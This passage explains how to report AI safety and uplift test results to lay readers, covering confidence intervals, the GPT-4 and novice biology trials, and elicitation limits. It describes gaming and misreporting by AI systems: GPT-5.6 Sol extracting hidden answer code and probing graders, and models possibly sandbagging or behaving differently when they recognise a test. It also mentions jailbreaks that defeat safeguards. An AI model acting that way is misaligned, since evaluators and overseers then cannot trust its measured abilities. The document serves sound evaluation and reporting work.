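Safety testers usually need only one half of the procedure. They need to check whether the gain could be larger than the upper bound, because nobody needs protection from a model making amateurs worse at a dangerous task. Even this half requires a large trial. If 20 percent of people would succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about 800 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a gain of 5 percentage points. That is around ten times the size of the largest laboratory trial of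 AI assistance published so far.

The choice of bound can determine the conclusion, so a company that wants to declare its model harmless has a motive to choose a wide one. In *Equivalence Tests*, a standard introduction to the method, Lakens (2017) advises researchers to set the bound before they see the results. Tomek and colleagues ask them to state it prominently and justify it. Some fields share a common bound. For example, regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of how much the body absorbs from each falls between 0.80 and 1.25. AI uplift has no agreed bound, and a 5-point gain could be trivial for a minor harm but intolerable for a catastrophic one. If a trial report doesn't give a bound, a writer can still report the upper end of the interval and let readers judge whether an effect of that size would worry them.

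### When nothing happened at all

Many tests of AI models produce no successes, and the usual formulas for confidence intervals don't work in that case. A shortcut called the rule of three can be used instead. As *Missing data as data* explains, if an event doesn't occur in *n* tries, the 95 percent interval for its rate runs from zero to 3/*n*. If a model gives no harmful answers in 100 tries, its rate of harmful answers could therefore still be as high as about 3 percent, or about 1 percent if it gives none in 300.

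The rule comes from finding the highest rate at which the event would still have a 5 percent chance of not occurring in any of the tries. If it happens at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of nearly 3/*n*.

The rule also works when every attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 of its attempts. The rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 25 percent, but it is rough with so few attempts, and the exact calculation gives 22 percent. The result is therefore compatible with a model that succeeds in only 78 percent of such attempts, which would still be a serious threat to the network.

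These limits hold only if the tries are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much weaker evidence than 300 different questions. For the invented model that failed 30 times to break into a practice network, the rule gives an upper limit of about 10 percent on the success rate, but that limit doesn't cover attacks using the hacking software that the testers left out.

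A small chance of getting a harmful answer also adds up when people can keep trying. If a method works 1 percent of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. For lay readers, it is therefore better to follow "none in 300 tries" with "so it could still happen up to once in every 100" than with "so it is very rare".

### GPT-4 and the two headlines

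One OpenAI trial shows how differently people can interpret the same result. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes the trial, which tested whether GPT-4, a model now long out of date, helped people find information about biological threats. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 people at student level worked through five written tasks. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the accuracy of each answer on a 10-point scale without knowing which half it came from. With GPT-4, the experts averaged 0.88 points higher and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant.

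OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. A rough calculation shows how large. Each comparison set 25 people against 25. With groups that small, a single test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between people). OpenAI also made many comparisons, which raised the risk of a false alarm, so it used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.001. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result at that threshold, GPT-4 would have had to raise the average user's score above those of more than 85 percent of the people without it.

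OpenAI nevertheless states in its report's summary that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. "At most" implies an upper limit, which would be the upper end of the confidence interval, but the summary doesn't give it. The gains of 0.88 and 0.25 are averages, which lie inside the range of plausible effects. Later in the report, OpenAI interprets the same data differently and writes that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability" to find such information.

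Two headlines about the same OpenAI trial gave opposite impressions of its result. A post on the forum GreaterWrong was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, while DailyAI published *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024). The trial measured a gain that it could not distinguish from chance, which the forum title reports as no effect. DailyAI's "could" and "maybe" are closer to the statistics, but both headlines are about attacks or weapons, and the participants had only written answers to questions. OpenAI had pointed out that information alone is not enough to create a threat.

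Both texts were more careful than their headlines. The forum post explained that the trial was too small to detect small effects, and DailyAI told readers it was not yet time to panic. Other outlets repeated OpenAI's upper limit on the risk. Gizmodo joked that OpenAI wanted its readers to know they were fine, "probably". Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, reported for Semafor that the model posed "at most" a slight risk. That headline presents an uncertain gain as both established ("makes it slightly easier") and the maximum ("only").

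Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected to this kind of coverage. He argued that OpenAI's research, carefully analysed, gave plenty of reason for concern. According to a later edit to the GreaterWrong post, he thought OpenAI had underestimated the effect by using the wrong statistical methods, and that a standard t-test would have given a significant result. OpenAI had used t-tests, so the dispute seems to be mainly about the correction for multiple comparisons. A footnote in OpenAI's report supports Marcus on the arithmetic, since it states that the difference in total accuracy, taken alone and without the correction, would have been significant.

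Each side was at least partly right about the statistics. Without a correction, a team that makes 50 comparisons can expect two or three false positives even if the model has no effect, and choosing total accuracy as the main outcome after seeing the results would be a way of choosing the answer. But OpenAI would have needed no correction if it had named total accuracy as its single main outcome beforehand. OpenAI also concedes in its report that the correction suits the wrong problem. Statisticians designed such methods to prevent false positives, but in a test for danger a false negative may do far more harm. Altman and Bland made a related point about public health in 1995, when they questioned whether a lack of evidence was a good enough reason to do nothing.

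Even a statistically significant result would not have settled the practical question, because nobody knew how much extra accuracy would make an attack more likely. OpenAI tried treating a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4, but the difference was again not significant, and OpenAI called for research on how large an effect would be meaningful. A fair one-sentence account would have been: "People with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on written questions, but the study was too small to show whether the model gives no help or a lot."

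The word "also" in the forum title refers to a study that the think tank RAND had published the same month. RAND had small teams plan a biological attack with or without AI models and found no significant difference between their plans. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state group. Walsh suspected that both RAND and OpenAI had overstated their results. He suspected this of RAND because it had examined only the ability to produce a plan. OpenAI thought its less reassuring conclusion might be due partly to its larger sample and partly to the special version of GPT-4 it had given the experts, which answered dangerous questions.

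### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Written answers are a poor guide to people's practical skills, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested those skills directly. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The main outcome, registered in advance, was how many people completed a core series of three tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

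The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Far fewer people finished, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

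The researchers later combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model to learn more from the data. The model produced several estimates that are easy to confuse, particularly because two of the intervals happen to end at the same number.

| What the ratio compares | AI group relative to internet group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core series, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing the core series, from the combined data | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
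| Succeeding at a "typical" task, from the combined data | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference. The bottom row gives the "1.4-fold" figure in the paper's abstract, and its interval runs from a success rate about a quarter lower with AI to one 2.6 times as high. Under the model, the probability of some benefit on a typical task is 85.5 percent. That is a good reason to suspect that AI helped, but it is weaker evidence than the same figure from a planned comparison would be, because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial and it depends on assumptions about how the tasks resemble one another.

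The trial is reassuring about beginners using the models of that time if only a tenfold or larger uplift matters, but it is inconclusive if a doubling matters, because every interval in the table includes 2. According to the paper, the field has no agreed definition of meaningful uplift.

Percentage points and ratios give different impressions of the same result, and both are correct. By Newcombe's method, a standard formula, the 95 percent interval for the difference in completion of the core series runs from about 10 points lower with AI to about 7 points higher. That excludes the rise of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for. But that rise was also a ratio of 2.1, which is well inside the interval for the ratio. Reporting only points therefore makes the result sound more reassuring than reporting only ratios. A writer can convey both by saying, "About 7 in 100 finished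 without AI, and the true figure with it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 17." This range treats the internet group's rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The paper can be quoted to support either a comforting summary or a frightening one. Its abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" beginners' completion of complex procedures, and its discussion states that access to them "did not improve completion" of the core series. Murphy and colleagues would count such wording as a misreading, since a trial with nine successes in total could easily have missed an improvement. A journalist who quoted either sentence alone would be accurate but would leave readers more reassured than the data justify.

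A journalist could make the result frightening by writing that AI makes beginners 42 percent more likely to succeed and leaving out the interval, or by picking the one task in which the groups differed most. On that task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025). Whether the trial found a significant boost on one task or on none therefore depends on which participants are counted. The full comparison deserves more trust, because people decide whether to keep attending after they are randomly assigned, and this can upset the balance between the groups.

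Some of the evidence for a benefit goes beyond that single task. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, but they do suggest that counting only finished tasks missed some progress.

The trial also has limits that its interval does not reflect. The researchers warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Participants faced no safety filters but had only four hours of training in using AI. No similar laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models appears to have been published since. The effect is much clearer on computer-based biology questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported in 2026 that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate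 as those without, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval lies entirely above 1, so the benefit on those questions is not in doubt, but the laboratory trial suggests that much of it may not carry over to laboratory work.

A fair account of the trial by Hong and colleagues for lay readers could run to three sentences:

"In a 2025 trial, 153 beginners attempted a difficult series of laboratory tasks. Of the 77 who could use AI, 4 finished the series, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. So few people finished that AI could have lowered the chance of success, left it unchanged or multiplied it by up to about two and a half. Results from all the tasks together, however, hint at a modest benefit. The trial tested beginners with mid-2025 models, so it doesn't show that newer models are safe or that any model is dangerous."

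The first sentence gives counts rather than percentages so that readers can see how few successes there were. The middle sentence puts the interval in plain words and presents the combined analysis as a hint. The last sentence makes clear to a legislator that the trial alone is no reason to relax safeguards or declare an emergency.

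## Reporting a test that may have missed what the model can do

A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for a badly designed test. The invented model that failed 30 times to break into a practice network might have succeeded every time if its testers had given it the right hacking software. If it had failed another 270 times without that software, the rule of three would have lowered the upper limit on its success rate from about 10 percent to about 1 percent, making a misleading result look more precise. Anyone who reports such a failure therefore has to find out what the testers did to help the model succeed, and how hard they tried.

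### How testers miss an ability

Minor choices in the design of a test can change the score. In *Building strong safety evaluations*, a November 2026 post of recommendations, Anthropic concedes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" ("eval" is short for evaluation). The post covers tests of how models respond to risky requests, but many of its warnings also apply to tests of what models can do. Ryan writes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that scores can depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on how the answer options are arranged.

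The format of a test can hide an improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a test of practical virology. OpenAI's o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent when they had to pick the single correct answer, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models the harder version it recommends, in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

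Testers may also deny a model the tools it needs, sometimes for good reasons. Ryan reports that after incidents during its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. That was probably prudent, but a model tested offline may look less capable than it is when someone connects it to the internet.

Short tests can miss what a patient user would find. Anthropic warns in its post that a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of the company's examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own, so a test of single questions would miss the problem.

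Refusals are especially easy to mistake for inability. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test each model with and without its safeguards. A test of the protected version shows how well the safeguards held against the attacks the testers tried, but not what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards with a jailbreak (a technique for defeating them), trained the refusals away or stole the model. Bowen and colleagues criticise Meta for publishing a single sentence about its tests of Llama 3.1 for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Meta did not say which version it had tested. In a separate study of hacking, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", yet they still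 refused requests.

Some faults make a model look more capable than it is. In guidance from May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain how they checked for refusals and for two errors that usually inflate a score. One is contamination, where the model has already seen the answers or can look them up. The other is reward hacking, where it exploits a flaw in the test to get credit for a task it hasn't done. A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine.

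### When a model recognises the test

In the limitations section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concedes that models' awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe". Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models could therefore "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, either on a person's instructions or of their own accord. The company also admits that its methods for measuring this awareness are imperfect. It is trying to make its tests more realistic, but also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realism, such as monitoring of models in use.

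Researchers have sometimes observed models recognising tests and changing their behaviour. Models may also do this more often than researchers can detect, and Anthropic cannot rule that out. A lay summary that merges these two claims will either play down what was observed or present a possibility as a finding.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR (2026) agreed with much of the assessment but thought that the model might have recognised when it was being tested, weakening the tests of whether it behaves as intended. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught.

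Knowing how often a model recognises a test is little help unless readers also know how this changes its behaviour. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit contained internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers given only the 43 percent figure cannot tell in which direction to adjust the audit's findings.

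OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models all respected warnings less well in a safety test than in similar real programming work, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported. Their scores were between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower in the test, though most people would probably expect a model to behave better when it recognises one. Much seemed to depend on how the model interpreted the test's purpose. Attempts succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when the model correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but 22.8 percent when the model took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, which called for the opposite behaviour. The test and real cases matched only approximately, and six models are too few to support a general rule.

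The safest course for a writer is to say that the model may have recognised the test and that this could have changed the result, and to give the direction of the change if anyone has measured it. This matters most when a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, because a model that underperformed on purpose would produce the same result as one that lacked the ability.

### From "the model cannot" to "we did not get it to"

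If a model breaks into 3 of 10 practice networks, someone with the same access to the model could copy the testers' method and expect about the same success, or find a better method and do more. Apart from chance, the test therefore shows the least that such a person could achieve. A score of zero is also a lower bound, but it is uninformative by itself because no score can be lower.

"The model cannot break into a company network" covers every method anyone might ever use. The testers know only about the methods they tried, so they should instead write "We did not get the model to break into a practice network, after trying this", and then describe what they tried. A lay reader doesn't need the prompts or the settings, but does need to know four things, which the table gives for the invented network test, with some further invented details.

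| What the reader needs to know | The invented network test |
|---|---|
| Who tried | Two software testers who had never worked as attackers |
| For how long | Four days, with 30 attempts |
| With what help | Ordinary prompts, no hacking software, and a version of the model that refuses some requests |
| How a determined outsider could have done more | Add the hacking software, train the refusals away, and keep trying for months |

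A short version could read: "Two testers tried for four days to get the model to break into a practice network, and failed. They did not give it the software that real attackers use, so attackers might succeed." The second sentence describes a specific gap, which is more useful than saying that all tests have limitations. A journalist can then ask whether anyone plans to repeat the test with the software.

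Some evaluators and developers are already this frank. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the top of their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that it is "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) put its main caveat about some of the tests in a heading: "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities."

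Reed and colleagues found less detail about elicitation in the reports that companies publish with their models. They used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, to assess the sections on such tests in three reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and missed the other seven. No report fully described how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, included an example question, or stated what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong.

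STREAM did not yet exist when the companies wrote these reports, and three reports from 2025 cannot show what developers disclose now. But Reed and colleagues had chosen companies that were already unusually open about this kind of testing. Even so, a journalist could not have fully learned from any of the three reports how hard the testers had tried.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), lists information that evaluators may need to withhold, such as safety-critical data and attack methods that would help criminals. This gives evaluators a reason to withhold a successful prompt, but rarely a reason to hide that three specialists spent two weeks writing prompts. Under STREAM, a developer can still get credit for sensitive details it leaves out if a third party vouches for them.

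A report can also state effort in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI reported that it had found no reusable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and that finding one by its method would probably cost more than $14,000. That figure assumes a low-effort attacker and leaves out some attacks that FAR.AI held back.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

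In June 2026, METR tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out long software tasks. Its usual measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is based on how long a skilled person would need, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 11 hours without stopping, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

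GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden checks METR would use to grade its work. METR (2026) got very different estimates depending on how it treated these cheating attempts.

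| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting the cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model.

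The mathematics shows why this loss matters so much. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is roughly

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 percent. Now take an invented model that completes 90 percent of one-hour tasks. If *b* is 1, its horizon is 9 hours, but if *b* is 0.5, its horizon is 81 hours. Only results on longer tasks can show which is right, and those were the results that METR had to discard for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hence the interval for the middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

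METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and a headline using any one of them would mislead readers in its own way. "New OpenAI model handles 11-hour tasks" would make the model look less capable than Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos Preview. "AI can now do seven weeks' work" would suggest an enormous leap, based on a figure about 24 times the 11-hour one. "71 hours" might look like a sensible middle value, but it is based on the least data. Even "between 11 and 270 hours" could mislead, because it looks like a confidence interval when the two numbers come from different counting rules.

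The specialist press mostly avoided this mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* put the cheating in the headline and the figures in the text. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* focused on the failed measurement, comparing it to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots, which is a reason to question the scale.

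METR still reached a conclusion about the model's risk. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR relied for this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says that the review did not change its conclusions. A lay version needs both the failed measurement and the judgement:

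"METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, in hours of human work. The model cheated so often that the estimate was either about 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR does not trust either figure. METR judged from other evidence, including scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model is not far ahead of its rivals and could not automate AI research on its own."

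Claude Mythos Preview posed a different problem, because it was too capable for METR's tasks. METR estimated that an early version had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and explained on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A headline that dropped "at least" would present the limit of the test as a measurement of the model. A better headline would be "AI model too capable for METR's tests to measure".

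The two results also don't show which model is better. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure of 11.3 hours is lower than 16, but its interval extends to 40 hours, and Mythos Preview's true value could be anywhere above 16.

Ruling out danger also becomes harder when models reach the top of a test. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low" but was less sure of it, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

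### When a failed search is good evidence

If writers attach the warning "tests can only show a minimum" to every result, readers may conclude that no negative finding is worth anything. The warning is equally true of a careless afternoon of testing and a thorough six-month investigation. How much a negative result counts depends on how likely the test was to detect the capability if the model had it, and readers can judge that only if they know how hard the testers tried.

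The most convincing negative findings come from testers who try to make the model as dangerous as they can. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used practice challenges like those in security competitions. Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability threshold in both fields.

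This evidence is limited because OpenAI was testing its own model, outsiders may later find better ways to train it, and the comparison depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. But the researchers had already done much of what a determined outsider would try, so the result deserves far more weight than Meta's sentence about Llama 3.1. A lay summary could read, "OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as it could, and the model still performed worse than an existing one that OpenAI had judged not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards."

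Bowen and colleagues similarly take it as a strong indication that a model poses minimal risk if testers find no dangerous ability in a version without safeguards and the finished version also refuses dangerous requests. They add that testers cannot always bring out everything a model can do, which makes the conclusion less certain but doesn't overturn it. When testers can't be that confident, a developer may choose a precautionary classification instead.

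An imprecise result can also be reassuring if every plausible value leads to the same decision. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour and 15 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, but METR still concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones in terms of the risks from automated AI research and from models operating beyond human control. A writer could tell lay readers, "The model can probably do tasks that take a person between one and six hours. METR does not think this makes it much riskier than earlier models."

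Sometimes confidence comes from evidence gathered after the test. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show it. METR was persuaded partly by its own later tests, and partly by the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field after its release. The lack of reports is informative because many people were using the model and such an achievement would have been hard to miss. An accurate summary would be "The risk is probably very low, although the company's original tests were not enough to show it."

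## Reporting that a danger could not be ruled out

When tests leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous, a developer may apply stronger safeguards anyway and announce that it "cannot rule out" the danger. Taken literally, this means only that the developer has not proved the model safe. Readers have to guess how much evidence of danger the developer has, and they may guess anything from none to a great deal.

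### How the phrase arises

The phrase follows from the rules that developers set for themselves. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models, required stronger safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. A model whose status was uncertain therefore received a precautionary classification.

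Such a rule can make sense even if the danger is unlikely. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss if a dangerous model goes out without the safeguards, and *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Precaution is worthwhile if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If the loss would be 50 times the cost of precautions, a developer should take them whenever the chance of danger is above about 2 percent. A reader who learns that a developer has added safeguards can therefore infer that the chance was above some threshold, but that threshold may be very low. None of the developers in the four cases below stated its threshold.

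Lay readers may interpret "we cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" in at least three ways. The table shows how each interpretation should affect the belief of a reader who initially thought there was a 20 percent chance of danger.

| What the reader hears | What happened | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It is logically possible | Nothing, since almost no danger is strictly impossible | 20% |
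| It is untested | Nobody ran a test that could tell | 20% |
| The tests were worrying | The model did well enough to raise concern | 50% |

The last figure assumes that a dangerous model would produce worrying results 80 percent of the time and a harmless one 20 percent of the time. In all four cases the developers had some results that worried them, but a reader could learn that only from the text around the phrase.

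### Two warnings about biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had never applied to a model before. These safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and had not determined whether the model required it.

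The evidence was suggestive, since Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested at the same time, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold. For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges), rewards for people who found ways past them, and tighter security against theft. It said it would keep testing and might remove the new safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

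Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the same finding to TIME in two ways. He said "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", referring to someone using the model to make something like COVID. He also said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", only that it was close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule it out. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes both remarks but opens with the possibility that new models might help terrorists engineer a pandemic. It also includes a more informative statement from Kaplan, that novices in Anthropic's uplift trials had performed at a "significantly greater" level with Claude Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models.

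The caveat became harder to find as the story spread. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* mentioned biological weapons in its headline but left Kaplan's caveat to the body. The newsletter writer Debbie Coffey got the story third-hand, from another newsletter that quoted Kaplan's first remark. The title of her post, *AI Endgame*, goes on to claim that Anthropic's new AI "makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons", stating as fact what Kaplan had said "might be possible".

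Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, but worded it the other way round. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm. That ability was the company's "High" threshold, and it chose to treat the model as if it had crossed that threshold.

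The test results in the card were mixed. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40 percent. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier model but worse than the typical expert. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions chosen because they required searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 had averaged 1.5.

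Seven invited experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and others who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still lack practical skills, and the model made errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models had already been on the verge of the threshold, and a series of small improvements could push a model over it even if no single improvement looked decisive. This is a sensible worry, but it gives lay readers no result they can point to.

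Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who said the company could not be sure the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Other outlets were less careful. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) asserts the danger in its headline, but its first sentence says only that the model "might" raise the risk. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* said testing had "revealed it could assist non-experts" in harmful actions, which OpenAI said it had not established. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, did better in *Risky Business*, which says OpenAI "believes there is a risk" that the model could help novices and is taking a precautionary approach.

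### Which way the words point

"We cannot rule out that it is dangerous" and "we have no definitive evidence that it is dangerous" can describe the same state of knowledge, but the first draws attention to the danger and the second to its absence. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this the direction of a phrase. In *The directionality of verbal probability expressions* (1999), they asked people whether a friend with migraine should try a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended it if there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did if its success was "quite uncertain". People translated the two phrases into similar numerical probabilities.

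The word "can" may also mislead readers. *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) found that people use it for the most extreme outcomes in a range, such as the longest time a battery might last, while listeners take it to mean that an outcome is fairly probable. If a tester writes that a model "can help a beginner" and means the worst case, a reader may think this is what usually happens.

These experiments did not involve AI findings or the phrase "cannot rule out". They suggest that Anthropic's wording should alarm readers more than OpenAI's, but the press coverage gives this little support, since journalists turned both into claims of danger. Choosing the direction of the statement carefully may influence people who read the original sentence but do little for those who see only a headline.

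Forensic experts use a similar phrase when they testify that a suspect "cannot be excluded" as the source of some DNA. They can say this whether half of all people would fit the sample or only one person in a billion would. In a city of a million, the suspect would be one of 500,000 candidates in the first case and probably the only candidate in the second. In *Commonwealth v. Mattei* (2010), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a jury should not have heard such testimony without statistics to show how much weight it deserved.

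People may also take the phrase as a weak claim when it comes without a number. In *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) varied how an examiner linked a bullet to the defendant's gun. Most softer wordings made little difference to verdicts, but convictions fell when the examiner said only that he could not exclude the gun. This result doesn't contradict the alarming AI headlines. The mock jurors could compare the phrase with other descriptions of a match they knew from their culture, and they got the testimony directly from the examiner rather than through a headline.

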